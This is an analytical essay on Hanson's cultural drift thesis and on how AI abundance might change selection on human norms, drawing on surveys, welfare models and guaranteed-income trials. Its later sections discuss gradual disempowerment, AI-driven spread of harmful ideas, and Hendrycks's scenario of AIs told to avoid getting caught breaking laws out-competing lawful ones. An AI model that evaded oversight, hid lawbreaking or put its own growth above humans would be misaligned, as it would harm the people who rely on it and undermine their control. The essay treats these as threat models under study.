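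The explanations also imply different outcomes under AI abundance. If parents have few children because of lost wages and the cost of preparing children for jobs, families should grow once nobody needs a job. If parents have few children because they copy admired people, family size will depend on whom they admire next. Champions in sport or music may have to give up as much of their youth as lawyers do, so birth rates could stay low if people copy them. Newson's account implies that family size would depend on whether people spent their free time with relatives.

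### Are cultures becoming more alike?

In step 2 of his argument, Hanson claims that variety among cultures has collapsed. He means variety in basic values about family, gender and religion, which surveys measure, rather than in the food, clothes and festivals that people happily borrow from one another.

The World Values Survey has polled representative samples in many countries since 1981. In *World Value Drift*, Hanson discusses an analysis of 40 of its questions in the 76 countries that took part more than once, with 406,185 respondents. Between 1981 and 2022, the countries' values moved further apart. They diverged most on questions about personal freedom, including those on homosexuality, euthanasia and obedience in children. When the survey first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. By the most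 recent surveys, the share had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan.

*Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* contrasts such findings with a "radiation model", in which modern life reduces cultural differences in much the same way wherever it arrives. The survey results conflict with that model. However, countries in the same region became more alike, and most of the worldwide divergence had happened by the 2000s.

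Greater differences between countries should also make selection between them easier. For attitudes to homosexuality, the standard deviation of national averages grew by 141%, which makes the variance about 5.8 times as large. If 10% of all variation originally lay between countries, and people within each country disagreed as much as before, the share between countries would have risen to about 39%. By the formula for group selection given earlier, a norm that harms individuals would then need a benefit to the group only about 1.6 times that harm, down from nine times. But this helps only if countries with worse norms lose out, and according to step 3 they seldom do.

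More recent evidence is mixed. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a 2025 survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, covered 150 norms about how to behave in ordinary situations. It found that the norms loosened over time but still differed between societies, so societies can move in the same direction without becoming the same.

Hanson can answer that the surveys cover the general public, whereas the shared culture in his argument belongs to elites. The surveys also span only forty years and 76 countries, while hundreds of thousands of village cultures disappeared over three centuries. These are fair points, and low birth rates support them to some extent. Canada and Hong Kong have moved apart on several moral questions, yet both have far too few births to maintain their populations. Still, the survey results count against any claim that variety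 in basic values is continuing to shrink.

### Who has a reason to worry?

After hearing Hanson speak in 2024, one listener asked from whose point of view drift is a problem. In the resulting post, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, the listener notes that Hanson tells people to look at culture from the outside but worries about losing liberal values, innovation and the precious things our civilisation has made, which only someone inside the culture would mind losing. The listener also asks why Hanson doesn't simply say that liberal societies have too few children to survive, without the theory of cultural evolution.

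Hanson replies that long-term projects need descendants, but this doesn't make adaptiveness a goal in itself. Values can also outlive the families that held them. Europeans kept reading Greek philosophy long after they stopped worshipping Greek gods, and few did so because they had Greek ancestors.

If Hanson is right, low fertility is only one of many symptoms of cultural drift, and even if a government solved it with generous payments to parents, nothing would correct the society's norms. The other symptoms he proposes include drug addiction, mental illness, excessive regulation and overspending on medicine. The evidence that norms are to blame for these is much weaker than it is for birth rates.

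### If the Amish inherit the earth

Hanson says that the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews) have been doubling about every twenty years. At that rate, a group of one million would pass eight billion in 260 years. The listener objects in the post that if such groups replaced a culture that doesn't reproduce, selection would be working as it should.

Hanson partly agrees, and counts differences in fertility as selection, but he objects that this selection is slow and destructive, and may not last. In *Our Big Oops*, the groups that take over eventually become rich and peaceful, merge into a new shared culture full of activists, and begin to drift too. In October 2026 Hanson was still warning that civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find another way to make cultures adapt.

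The projection depends heavily on how many children stay. If another quarter of each generation left, the group would grow by only half every twenty years and would need about 440 years to pass eight billion. If half left, it would stop growing. A larger group would probably find it harder to keep outside influences away, since it would need more land, trade and dealings with the state. Hanson's comparison with the early Christians, who doubled about as fast for three centuries, doesn't show that births alone could sustain this growth, because Christianity also grew by converting adults.

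*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by someone who interviewed Hanson at length, questions whether such a future would be so bad. By some counts, about 10% of Americans descend from the *Mayflower* Puritans, an insular group with large families, and those descendants now hold all sorts of views. People who value something rare, such as an unusual devotion to truth, might do better to protect it directly, as monasteries protected books, than to try to repair cultural evolution as a whole.

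### Does deliberate change count as drift?

Many of Hanson's examples are changes that people fought for, although the word "drift" suggests that nobody directs them. A reader of *Culture Drift Predicts Decadence* also pointed out that a slide towards selfishness has a direction, and would call it selection at two levels, in which individuals or departments gain at the expense of their group. This diagnosis affects the choice of remedy, because the usual remedies for such conflicts are supervision from above, enforcement among equals and harsher competition between groups.

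Hanson replies that people may have excellent reasons for a change, but they have no grounds for expecting it to be adaptive unless something tests the result and reverses failures. He summed this up in the title of a September 2026 post, *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*. He told Rutt that any single change might be good or bad, but a thousand of them together are probably bad.

That conclusion assumes there is no feedback, but there is some. People notice when a reform makes them miserable, and they vote, argue, divorce or emigrate in response. But they mostly notice how it affects their own lives, and they may never see how it affects the number of people alive in 200 years. Feedback on birth rates is therefore poor, while feedback on honesty in business is probably quite good.

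A commenter on *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asks whether we would be better off if culture had been frozen in 1500. Most people now consider it an improvement that women can vote, though this would have horrified most people then. Hanson could accept this and still hold that the change was maladaptive, because his argument is about survival, not justice.

Drift in Hanson's sense therefore needn't be value drift, which requires that people who held the earlier values would reject the change on reflection. Some of Globo's writers opposed Brazil's military government and used their plots to promote freedom and women's independence. Many viewers who had two children instead of four may have been glad, and their mothers might have agreed if they had known they had the choice. To show that a society has lost values it should have kept, Hanson would need evidence about what people would endorse as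 well as about births.

### Does innovation need people?

Hanson forecasts that innovation will stop as populations shrink. He argues in *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate* that progress slows because people make the easiest discoveries first, but a richer world that knows more can pursue more ideas. Growth has been roughly exponential, so these two effects must have about balanced. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he concludes that if population and then the economy shrink, innovation will shrink in proportion and "grind to a halt", perhaps for many centuries.

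To see how strong this claim is, suppose the number of new ideas each year falls in proportion to a population that halves every 50 years, as it would with roughly 1.4 children per woman. All new ideas from then on would total only about 72 years' worth at the starting rate.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift* calls this the weakest part of Hanson's case. It notes that the economist Charles Jones, whose models Hanson relies on, described their results as a possibility, not a forecast. Robert Boyd has also argued that, because of universities and laboratories, progress depends less on population size than it did when villagers improved their tools by chance. Hanson thinks Boyd is wrong and probably unfamiliar with the relevant economics.

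Evidence from the recent past supports the optimists. MIT Stone Center's *Birth Rates and Economic Growth* (2026) summarises research that links lower birth rates to higher output per worker. To find out why, the researchers compared countries' losses in the Second World War. Civilian deaths made populations smaller without changing their age structure much, while military deaths removed mainly young men. The comparison suggested that productivity had risen because young workers were scarce, not because populations were smaller. But this research covers decades when the world's population was still growing and a shrinking country could adopt ideas from elsewhere, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if every country shrank at once.

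The one exception Hanson allows is that cheap AI as capable as people could replace the missing workers and keep innovation going. When *Considerations on Cultural Drift* appeared, he doubted this would happen in the 50 to 100 years before innovation ran down. That doubt looks much weaker now. During 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics and computer science, sometimes with very little human help, and did a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. People may still have to decide which problems matter and run slow experiments in laboratories and hospitals, but the supply of new ideas no longer depends only on how many people are born.

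If machines keep innovation going, Hanson's forecast of a long economic decline is much weaker, but his claim that norms are drifting still holds. Economic decline was one of the few remaining ways a rich society might have discovered that its norms were failing. With AI to make up for missing workers, a society could have very few children for generations without becoming poorer, and would have even less reason to change its norms.

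## How values have changed under prosperity and security

Values changed along with birth rates as countries became rich and safe. Most people born in Western Europe after 1945 have never gone hungry or lived through an invasion, and Sweden has for decades paid people who are too ill to work. Because need has weakened in such places but has not disappeared, they offer a partial test of premise 3, which holds that once selection on norms ends, they change in ways unrelated to their usefulness.

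Prosperity and security could have changed values in two ways. People may adjust their values flexibly to safety and plenty, much as moose that grow up without predators are less watchful. Safety would then push values in the same direction almost everywhere, and danger would soon push them back. Alternatively, values may drift because mistakes no longer have consequences. Societies would then move in different directions, and danger would restore the old norms only slowly, as people who had abandoned them suffered for it. In the first case, some of the changes Hanson worries about would not be drift by his own definition.

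### Growing up safe

Around 1970, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart began to study which goals Western Europeans wanted their countries to put first. He classed people who chose order and stable prices as materialists, and those who chose free speech and more say in government as post-materialists. He theorized that people give most weight to whatever was scarce when they were young and keep roughly the same priorities for life. A country's values should therefore lag decades behind its prosperity, because they change mainly as younger generations replace older ones.

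Inglehart reports in *Changing values among western publics* that among people aged 65 or over in six countries, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by 12 to 1. Among those born after the Second World War, post-materialists slightly outnumbered materialists.

A single survey can't rule out the possibility that people become more materialist as they age. Later surveys can help, and Inglehart concludes from 35 years of them that the predicted change between generations took place. But because a person's age equals the year of the survey minus the year of birth, researchers can't fully separate the effects of age, generation and current events without making an assumption about at least one of them.

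Inglehart's later work used the World Values Survey, which by 2011 had covered countries with almost 90% of the world's population (Inglehart and Welzel, 2011). Christian Welzel uses the survey to measure "emancipative values", which favour personal freedom and equal opportunities. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural differences, reports that these values rose in almost every country sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Across 49 countries, gains in wealth and gains in emancipative values each predicted the other. Many countries had no early surveys, so Welzel estimated some of the changes by extrapolation.

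This common direction fits the idea of a flexible response and is compatible with the worldwide divergence of values. If support for some freedom rises from 30% to 70% in a rich country and from 20% to 30% in a poor one, both move in the same direction, but the gap between them grows from 10 points to 40. Pakistan's growing emphasis on obedience is harder to explain, unless life there has come to feel less secure.

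The shared direction of change is weaker evidence of an evolved response to safety than it seems, because countries influence one another. If ten countries changed independently and at random, all ten would move in the same direction only about one time in 500. But if their people watch the same films and their students attend the same universities, one fashion could spread to all ten without any such response.

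The survey questions are also hard to interpret. More people may choose stable prices as a national goal just because inflation is high that year. Questions about freedom or obedience may mean different things in different countries.

*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, which used 11 years of data on the same people, found few differences between generations. The only difference that fitted the theory was that people born in difficult economic times cared less about pleasure. Economic growth went with more concern for kindness and achievement and less for excitement, which is not a general move towards self-expression. The study covered one rich country and measured values differently from Inglehart, so it doesn't refute the worldwide pattern, but it suggests that "self-expression" is too simple a description of how prosperity changes people's values.

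### What danger does to norms

If people adjust their values in response to safety, danger should reverse the change. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* describes two studies that found something like this. During the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon, young Israelis gave more importance to tradition, power and security, and less to pleasure, independence and the welfare of others. Finnish adolescents valued security more after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but soon returned to their earlier level. Values that changed at random would be unlikely to follow events so closely. However, both studies measured short-term changes in questionnaire answers, and norms about marriage or work might respond much more slowly.

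The psychologist Michele Gelfand similarly links the strictness of a culture's norms to threat. She calls a culture "tight" if it has strict norms and punishes people who break them, and "loose" if it is more permissive. A 2011 study by Gelfand and colleagues compared 33 nations on this scale, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021) gives Brazil, Greece and the United States as examples of loose cultures. "Threat is a big predictor of tightness," Gelfand told The Diamondback, a student newspaper, and she suggested that terrorism might recently have made the United States tighter.

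If Gelfand is right, usefulness still shapes norms when they loosen in safe times. Strict rules help people coordinate in a flood or a war, but they also discourage experiments. When the danger has passed, a society that relaxes its rules gives up strictness it no longer needs and gains more variety.

In 2019, Joshua Jackson, Gelfand and colleagues looked for such a change over a much longer period. They counted words in American books published since 1800, comparing words about following rules with words like "allow", "freedom" and "choose". According to the University of Maryland, words about rules became rarer and words about freedom more common, while Congress passed fewer laws and films and television contained more profanity. In the same data, tighter periods had less debt and fewer teenage pregnancies, but also fewer patents and feature films.

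Koplenig and Wolfer (2022), in *Both the validity of the cultural tightness index and the association*, argue that these links are spurious. Any two quantities that rise over two centuries will appear to be related, even if neither affects the other. Feature films did not exist in 1800, for example, so their production would correlate with anything else that rose over the period. The kinds of books published also changed, so word counts may reflect changes in publishing more than changes in norms. American norms may well have loosened, but these data can't establish that greater safety caused this.

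### A work norm that depends on the neighbours

*Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State* (Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull, 1999) models a norm that people should live off their own work. In the model, someone deciding whether to live on benefits considers both the lost income and the shame of breaking the norm, and the shame is stronger when more people work.

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 10 value their free time at 12 units, 60 at 7, and 30 at 3. The shame of not working equals 8 units multiplied by the share of the town that works. People stop working if they value their free time more than the lost income and the shame combined.

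Suppose people who stop working lose 2 units of income. If 90 people work, shame adds 7.2 units, for a total loss of 9.2, so only the ten people who value free time most live on benefits. If only 30 people work, shame adds 2.4 units, for a total loss of 4.4, so the middle group prefers to stay on benefits. With the same benefits, the town can therefore remain at either 90 or 30 people working.

A recession could move the town from one state to the other. The table starts with 90 people at work and shows how many of the middle group would have to lose their jobs before the rest of that group left too. It also shows how many people would work after the jobs came back.

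| Income lost by not working | Job losses that tip the town | People who work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | 30 |
| 2 | 28 | 30 |
| 1 | 16 | 30 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the last row, people are just as well off without a job, as they might be under AI abundance. Nobody leaves work at first, because shame alone is enough to keep 90 people in their jobs. But losing three jobs is now enough to end the norm, and it doesn't return even after the jobs come back.

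*Social Norms, the Welfare State, and Voting* (Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull, 1996) showed that smooth changes in outside conditions can cause sudden jumps once people also vote on taxes and benefits. *Social Norms and Welfare State Dynamics* (Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull, 2002) added a delay before the norm against living on benefits adjusts, and showed that a temporary rise in unemployment can then keep more people on benefits for a long time. It also found that voters choose less generous benefits if the norm can weaken in this way, so a society might act to protect it.

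Swedish data give the theory some support. Martin Ljunge's *Increasing Demands on the Welfare State?* examined claims for social insurance, such as sick pay, during decades in which the rules stayed the same. It found that the share of people who claimed was almost one percentage point higher in each successive cohort. In many other countries, younger people also had more relaxed attitudes to claiming benefits.

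If the norm depends on other people's behaviour, younger Swedes should claim more benefits where older people have claimed more. Ljunge (2012), in *The Spirit of the Welfare State?*, estimated that older people's influence accounts for about half of the difference between generations. Because a shared cause, such as a bad local economy, might lead both groups to claim more, Ljunge also used mortality rates to predict how much older people claimed. Older people's health presumably has little direct effect on how the young feel about benefits. The estimated influence was even stronger with this method.

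Parents may be part of the explanation. In *Raising Children to Work Hard*, Lindbeck and Nyberg argue that parents teach their children to work hard partly to avoid having to support them. Children know that loving parents won't let them go hungry, so instilling a sense of duty works better than threatening to cut them off. Generous social insurance gives parents less reason to instil that sense of duty, and Lindbeck and Nyberg report evidence that parents respond this way.

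The Swedish change is clearly in the direction we would expect from premise 3, since the norm is tiring and has become less useful to the people who follow it. It is less clear that anything of value was lost. Some older Swedes may have gone to work when they were ill, and workers who stay home with influenza also protect their coworkers.

### A thousand dollars a month

Historical trends have several possible causes, but a randomised trial can isolate the effect of money. From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities in Texas and Illinois gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate incomes. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants' household income had averaged about $29,900 a year, so the $1,000 payments raised it by about 40%. Recipients kept the money whether or not they worked.

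*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be employed than the control group and worked one to two fewer hours a week. Excluding the payments, their own income was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners reduced their hours by a similar amount. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, with no detectable increase in time on childcare or self-improvement.

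These effects grew during the trial, then began to shrink as its end approached and recipients looked harder for work. After the trial, the differences in employment and earnings were smaller and no longer statistically significant. This looks more like a response to the money than a lasting change in how people felt about work.

Their stated attitudes moved in the opposite direction. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important for individuals, for society, and as a condition for receiving government help. One of the researchers, Broockman (2024), cautions that recipients may have answered this way to avoid seeming to misuse the money. If so, the norm was still strong enough that recipients felt they should defend themselves.

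Another result could have a similar explanation. During the trial, recipients were 4.2 percentage points more likely than the control group to report a health problem or disability that limited their work. Vivalt and colleagues mention that people without jobs may think of themselves as disabled to reduce the stigma of not working. But the money may also have led to more diagnoses by paying for medical care. The difference was no longer significant in the last main survey.

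Most political views did not change. Recipients did not become more liberal or conservative, vote more often or trust the government more. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024), a summary from the organisation that ran the study, reports that recipients felt slightly warmer towards their own and other racial groups, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. They also liked their state's governor a little more. OpenResearch suggests that people in a better mood feel better about almost everything, including things unrelated to the money.

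Other trials have found even less effect on work. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income In The Wild*, concludes that American pilots on average did not noticeably discourage work. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) reports that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in 30 randomised pilots, though only four of these gave money to at least 500 people. In poorer countries, cash seems to make people work more. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, cites an analysis of 72 programmes that found a strong positive effect on labour supply. This may be because some people there can't afford the tools, stock or transport they need to earn a living.

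None of these trials could show the collapse that Lindbeck and colleagues describe, because they measure how people respond to money while the norm around them remains in place. A recipient in Dallas still lived among people who worked, so the shame of not working stayed much the same. In the invented town, income without work changed nobody's behaviour until enough neighbours had left their jobs, so an experiment on a few residents would have found no effect.

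### Why people say they work

People may also keep working because they like it. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and sorted workers by what they valued most about their jobs.

| Main reason for valuing a job | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | About 33% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% |
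| Belonging and company | 23% |
| Recognition and prestige | 17% |

Most people said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but 20% said they would stay even if offered 120% of it. The shares were similar for rich and poor workers and for office and manual workers. People who enjoyed their work for its own sake were especially likely to refuse the offer.

For this last group, work is a value and not only a norm, so they might still value it after the norm is gone. The other non-financial reasons are less secure, because a job gives prestige only while other people admire those who have it, and an office provides company only while colleagues still go there.

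These answers are hard to reconcile with the trial, in which a 40% increase in household income reduced work by 5% to 6%. If the effect grew in proportion, doubling household income would reduce work by only about 14%, yet most of Jacobs's respondents said they would quit for their full salary. However, respondents would have to give up the job to get the money, while recipients in the trial could keep both. People could also keep their jobs while receiving a universal share of what AI produces, but a job might then pay very little.

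### Arguments that gain ground

Some changes in moral opinion may have little to do with money or danger. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) propose a theory in *Global directions of change in moral norms* in which arguments about harm, fairness and liberty drive such changes. An earlier version of the theory covered only harm and fairness. Both liberals and conservatives find these arguments relevant, while arguments from authority, loyalty and purity appeal mainly to conservatives. A position with better arguments about harm and fairness should therefore gain support in both groups, and the greater its advantage, the faster its support should grow.

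Suppose 30% of a country supports a reform, and neither supporting nor opposing it makes people richer or leads them to have more children. Each year, arguments for the reform convert 3% of opponents, and arguments against it convert 1% of supporters. Support would reach about 55% after 20 years and settle at 75%. If the arguments converted 2% of each side instead, support would reach only 41% after 20 years and settle at 50%.

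The researchers tested the earlier version against 44 years of public opinion data on 74 issues and found that it predicted the direction and speed of change well. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* gives same-sex marriage as an example. Its supporters appealed to fairness and its opponents mostly to authority and purity, and opinion moved quickly. Opinion on euthanasia, where both sides have strong arguments, has moved more slowly.

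In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) tested the psychology behind the theory by giving 375 people arguments about nine moral issues. They expected arguments about harm and fairness to persuade people of all political views, and arguments about authority, loyalty and purity to persuade conservatives. Their results gave this some support.

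Rising security alone can't easily explain why opinion in the same country moved quickly on one issue and slowly on another. But the theory relies on people's judgements about which arguments fit each position. Liberals and conservatives today largely agree on these judgements, but people in 1970 might not have. Many thought that homosexuality harmed children, so they also had an argument based on harm. Part of the change in opinion may therefore have come from new beliefs about the facts.

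This process gives values a direction without material selection. It also makes premise 3 less worrying. A norm that survives many arguments about harm probably hurts fewer people than one that doesn't, so the change is related to human welfare even if it doesn't help anyone survive or become wealthier. Whether it counts as value drift depends on whether the winning arguments are good or merely persuasive.

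The process also depends on free discussion. Strimling told Nautilus that people need effective arguments but also have to be discussing the question. A norm that nobody questions could persist however weak the case for it. Such arguments may also do little to support norms about thrift or patience, since breaking those norms often harms nobody else.

### How close these cases come to AI abundance

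In all these cases, most people still had to work, and firms and countries still competed. Swedes could claim sick pay only because other people paid taxes, and a government that let too many people live on benefits would eventually have run short of money. AI abundance would remove that limit. The Swedish trend could then continue much further, or it could stop once the people who dislike their jobs have left them.

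Safety has probably changed more completely than need has. Many Europeans have lived their whole lives without war or hunger, so the evidence about self-expression and strict norms may carry over to AI abundance fairly well. But people would also have to feel safe. Gelfand's research suggests that their norms would become stricter if they had plenty but feared losing control to AI systems or their owners.

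A flexible response might also fail in conditions that are new to humans. Human ancestors had good and bad years, and a tendency to relax in the good ones may have served them well. But they never had good years that lasted for generations and required no work from anyone. People might respond to such a world in a way that is predictable but bad for them, much as an appetite suited to scarce sugar leads people to overeat when sugar is plentiful.

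The work norm is the hardest to project because the evidence is limited. The trials were short and reached only a few people in each community. The Swedish evidence covers a whole society, but it comes from a system that still needed most adults to work. Alaska comes closer in one way, since it pays nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from oil money, but the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, far too little to live on.

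## Would AI abundance end selection on norms or replace it?

Even if Alaska's dividend were large enough to live on, it would still come from a government that could cut it. People with no other income would have a strong reason to care what that government thought of them, and norms that pleased it might spread as a result. This is a problem for premise 2, which holds that AI abundance removes selection on norms. Abundance would remove hunger, which is only one of the pressures that have made some norms spread and others disappear.

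### Which pressures would remain

| Pressure | Norms it has favoured | Likely effect of AI abundance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Thrift, hard work, food sharing | Removes it, as long as everyone gets a share |
| Employment | Punctuality, schooling, reliability | Removes most of it |
| War | Courage, obedience, loyalty | Keeps the danger, but makes soldiers less useful |
| Rivalry between states | Education, rule of law, political freedom | Keeps it, but may change which norms win |
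| Differences in birth rates | Large families, distance from outsiders | Keeps it and may strengthen it |
| Competition for attention | Whatever people notice and repeat | Strengthens it |
| Deliberate persuasion | Whatever the persuader wants | Strengthens it |

AI abundance would most clearly weaken the selection on norms that comes from hunger and employment. Someone who gets a full share of what machines produce could oversleep every day and still have enough, so thrift and punctuality would lose most of their practical use. Some jobs, such as priest or footballer, might survive because customers want a human, but few people would depend on them for a living.

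The Turkana punish men who avoid raids because raids depend on men taking part. A state whose machines did the fighting could still lose a war, and its norms could disappear with it. Shame about cowardice would do little to prevent such a defeat, and norms about who may command the machines would matter much more.

Differences in birth rates might matter more, since parents would no longer have to choose between income and another child. Selection through birth rates would still be slow. Even a group that doubled every twenty years, as Hanson says the Amish do, would need about two centuries to grow from 0.1% of a population to half, if everyone else's numbers stayed the same. This selection favours large families whether or not they make people happy. It would work far faster among digital minds, which could copy themselves.

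People without jobs would have more free time, but AI can produce far more songs, stories and sermons than anyone could take in. An idea would then spread mainly by being hard to ignore. Companies, churches and governments could also use AI to promote the norms they prefer, and experiments already show that AI can be very persuasive.

### Living on someone else's machines

The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks governments treat citizens well largely because they need them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says in an interview with Rob Wiblin. He argues that countries which educated their people and gave them political power built stronger economies and armies than their rivals, and that this advantage disappears once AI does the work and the fighting.

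If this is right, rivalry between states would still select norms but would stop favouring democracy. It might favour repression, because millions of people without jobs would have time to protest, and a government that tolerated the protests might fall behind one that didn't. The historical claim is hard to test, since many countries became rich, literate and democratic around the same time. Democracies might keep their rights out of habit, or because their constitutions make them hard to remove.

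Transfers could also set citizens against one another. People who earn their own living lose little when a neighbour succeeds, but if everyone lives on shares of a fixed sum, more for one person means less for another. Duvenaud compares the recipients to baby birds cheeping for food. The government would have to decide whose way of life deserved support, and people would have a reason to argue that other ways of life didn't. Duvenaud concedes that citizens might instead unite to demand a larger sum.

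Flattery could then replace hard work in the earlier town example. Suppose AI makes work unnecessary, but officials give a little extra to people who praise them in public. If learners copy these people as readily as they once copied hard workers, and drop the habit just as often, public flattery will settle at 45% of the town, as hard work did.

Much therefore depends on how people get their share. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that criticises the paper, suggests that the state could give everyone money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. Their income would then no longer depend on a new political decision every year. Jan Kulveit, another of the paper's co-authors, replied that property rights also need a state to enforce them, so people would rely on the state more than they do now. The critic answered that incomes already depend entirely on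 the state's protection.

A state that ruins its citizens today loses taxpayers and soldiers, but under AI abundance it wouldn't. Selection on norms could be strong if the state paid people only for good behaviour, but there would be almost none if everyone received an equal payment that no official could adjust.

### When ideas no longer need human hosts

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar argument about culture. The need for human hosts has limited how harmful a custom could be, since one that killed or ruined all its followers would have nobody left to pass it on. AI weakens this limit because it can create, spread and select cultural material itself, with people less and less involved. Kulveit generalizes the argument in the essay *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, saying that economies, states and culture serve human interests, to the extent they do, mostly because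 they have needed humans.

Kulveit illustrates the limit in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. As far as Kulveit can tell, nobody believes the prophecy today. Kulveit compares ideas like this to a virus that kills its hosts too quickly to spread well. A virus that lives mainly in another species has no such limit, because it can keep spreading however many people it kills.

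Machines could sustain a harmful belief that would otherwise die out. Suppose a belief ruins half its followers each year, and the average follower converts 0.2 new people a year. A group of 100 followers would shrink to 70 after one year and to about 3 after ten. If machines also convert 30 people a year, whatever happens to the followers, the group will stay at 100 and the belief will ruin 50 people every year.

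Someone would have to pay for the machines, however. Kulveit thinks ideas that destroy their followers outright are less likely than ideas that persuade people to spend their resources on having AI spread those ideas. In the example, followers could fund the belief's spread if the average follower gave enough to convert another 0.3 people a year. The belief would still need human money, but it could do far more damage than one that people had to spread without AI.

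AI systems already learn some cultural material from one another through what people publish. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot notorious in early 2023 for hostile and emotional conversations. Users posted transcripts online, and later models that had learned from such material could imitate the persona. Kulveit gives the example of Google's AI, which in May 2024 recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, an idea that came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article in support of it. In both cases, the spread still depended partly on people, who found the material funny or alarming enough to share.

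According to the paper, AI will also speed up cultural change. People can take years to develop a new ideology or learn how to resist one, while machines could quickly produce and test many versions. People's defences might then always be out of date. But people may not adopt new ideas as quickly as machines can produce them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the main reply, arguing that even if AI produces most culture, humans with money will still decide what sells. If an idea exploits people, they will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who flourish. This would be functional selection through a different mechanism. It works only if people can see who is flourishing, and abundance could make that harder, since unhappiness in a comfortable home is less visible than bankruptcy.

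Kulveit objects that culture shapes what customers want, so whoever produces it influences demand as well as supply. Very rich people, for instance, pick up political ideas from anonymous accounts run by people with almost no money. The critic responds that humans will own the AI systems that produce culture, and so will still control this influence. That control may protect the owners better than everyone else.

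Readers also objected that an idea that doesn't need people isn't necessarily bad for them. Most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa followers, yet more than nine million Xhosa are alive today. Another objection was that AI may become so good at holding people's attention that extra spending hardly helps. Groups that care about human welfare could then compete with only 1% of their opponents' budget, and people could choose between the two sides on other grounds.

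### Does competition make values better or worse?

Abundance might not last. Duvenaud expects people to live comfortably, perhaps for a long time, until the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce again. People and machines would then compete for it, and selection would return in a harsher form. This might be bad for values, depending on how competition changes them.

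In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition created the values people most admire. Kindness, honour and justice help groups cooperate, and a group that cooperates can beat individuals who don't. Anger and envy also help, because they lead people to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Freedom from competition, or slack, mostly produces drift rather than improvement, since most changes to a useful design make it worse. Cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, and Millidge lists six.

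- Agents have roughly equal power, so a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- They can gain from dealing with one another.
- Cheating and deception are possible, but the group has ways to prevent them.
- Agents remember past dealings and have reputations.
- They can communicate well enough to reach agreements.
- They can't calculate the best action in every case, so they rely on general rules such as "thou shalt not steal".

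Millidge is unsure whether AI systems would meet these conditions. One system might become far stronger than the rest, or systems might monitor one another so well that cheating became impossible. They might merge instead of trading, or each pursue a single goal for so long that they had little to offer one another. A system with enough computing power might also work out exactly when stealing would benefit it, and so not need a rule against it.

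The conditions might also fail among people. Suppose two neighbours each gain 3 points a week while both deal fairly and 1 point a week once they have fallen out. A neighbour who cheats gains 5 points that week, and then they fall out for good. Dealing fairly earns at least as much as cheating in the long run if the chance that they will still be neighbours the following week is at least 50%. A guaranteed income adds the same amount in every case, so it doesn't change this threshold. But if machines can supply most of what a neighbour used to, falling out does less harm. If each neighbour gets 2.5 points a week after a quarrel instead of 1, the threshold rises to 80%.

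Abundance could therefore weaken honesty between neighbours without making anyone poorer. This fits the Tsimane, who still share food because they need their neighbours.

Millidge was responding to a fear the writer Scott Alexander expressed in the essay *Meditations on Moloch*. If AI systems can copy themselves quickly, they may multiply until resources are scarce. Any system that uses resources to pursue values other than its own growth will then lose to one that doesn't, until growth is the only value left.

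In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) describes how this could begin with ordinary business. One company tells its AI not to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second system has more options, so it generally does better, and other companies copy it. Many generations of AI could pass within a human lifetime, so selection could work far faster than it does in animals.

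Millidge answers that fierce competition in nature has not made everything alike. Many kinds of plankton compete in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, and no species has enough energy to be the best at everything. Competition can therefore preserve variety, but this example gives no reason to expect the winners to be kind. Cooperation evolved mostly among creatures of similar power. People cooperate with one another on a huge scale but have often treated chimpanzees badly. AI systems might likewise keep their promises to one another but not to us.

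A system with good values could also compete as hard as its rivals and act on its values later. This would work only if it could ensure that its copies and successors shared those values, and checking them takes effort that could otherwise go into growth. Suppose the system therefore grows by 8% a year, while a careless rival grows by 10%. If the two start out equal, the rival will be about six times as large after a century.

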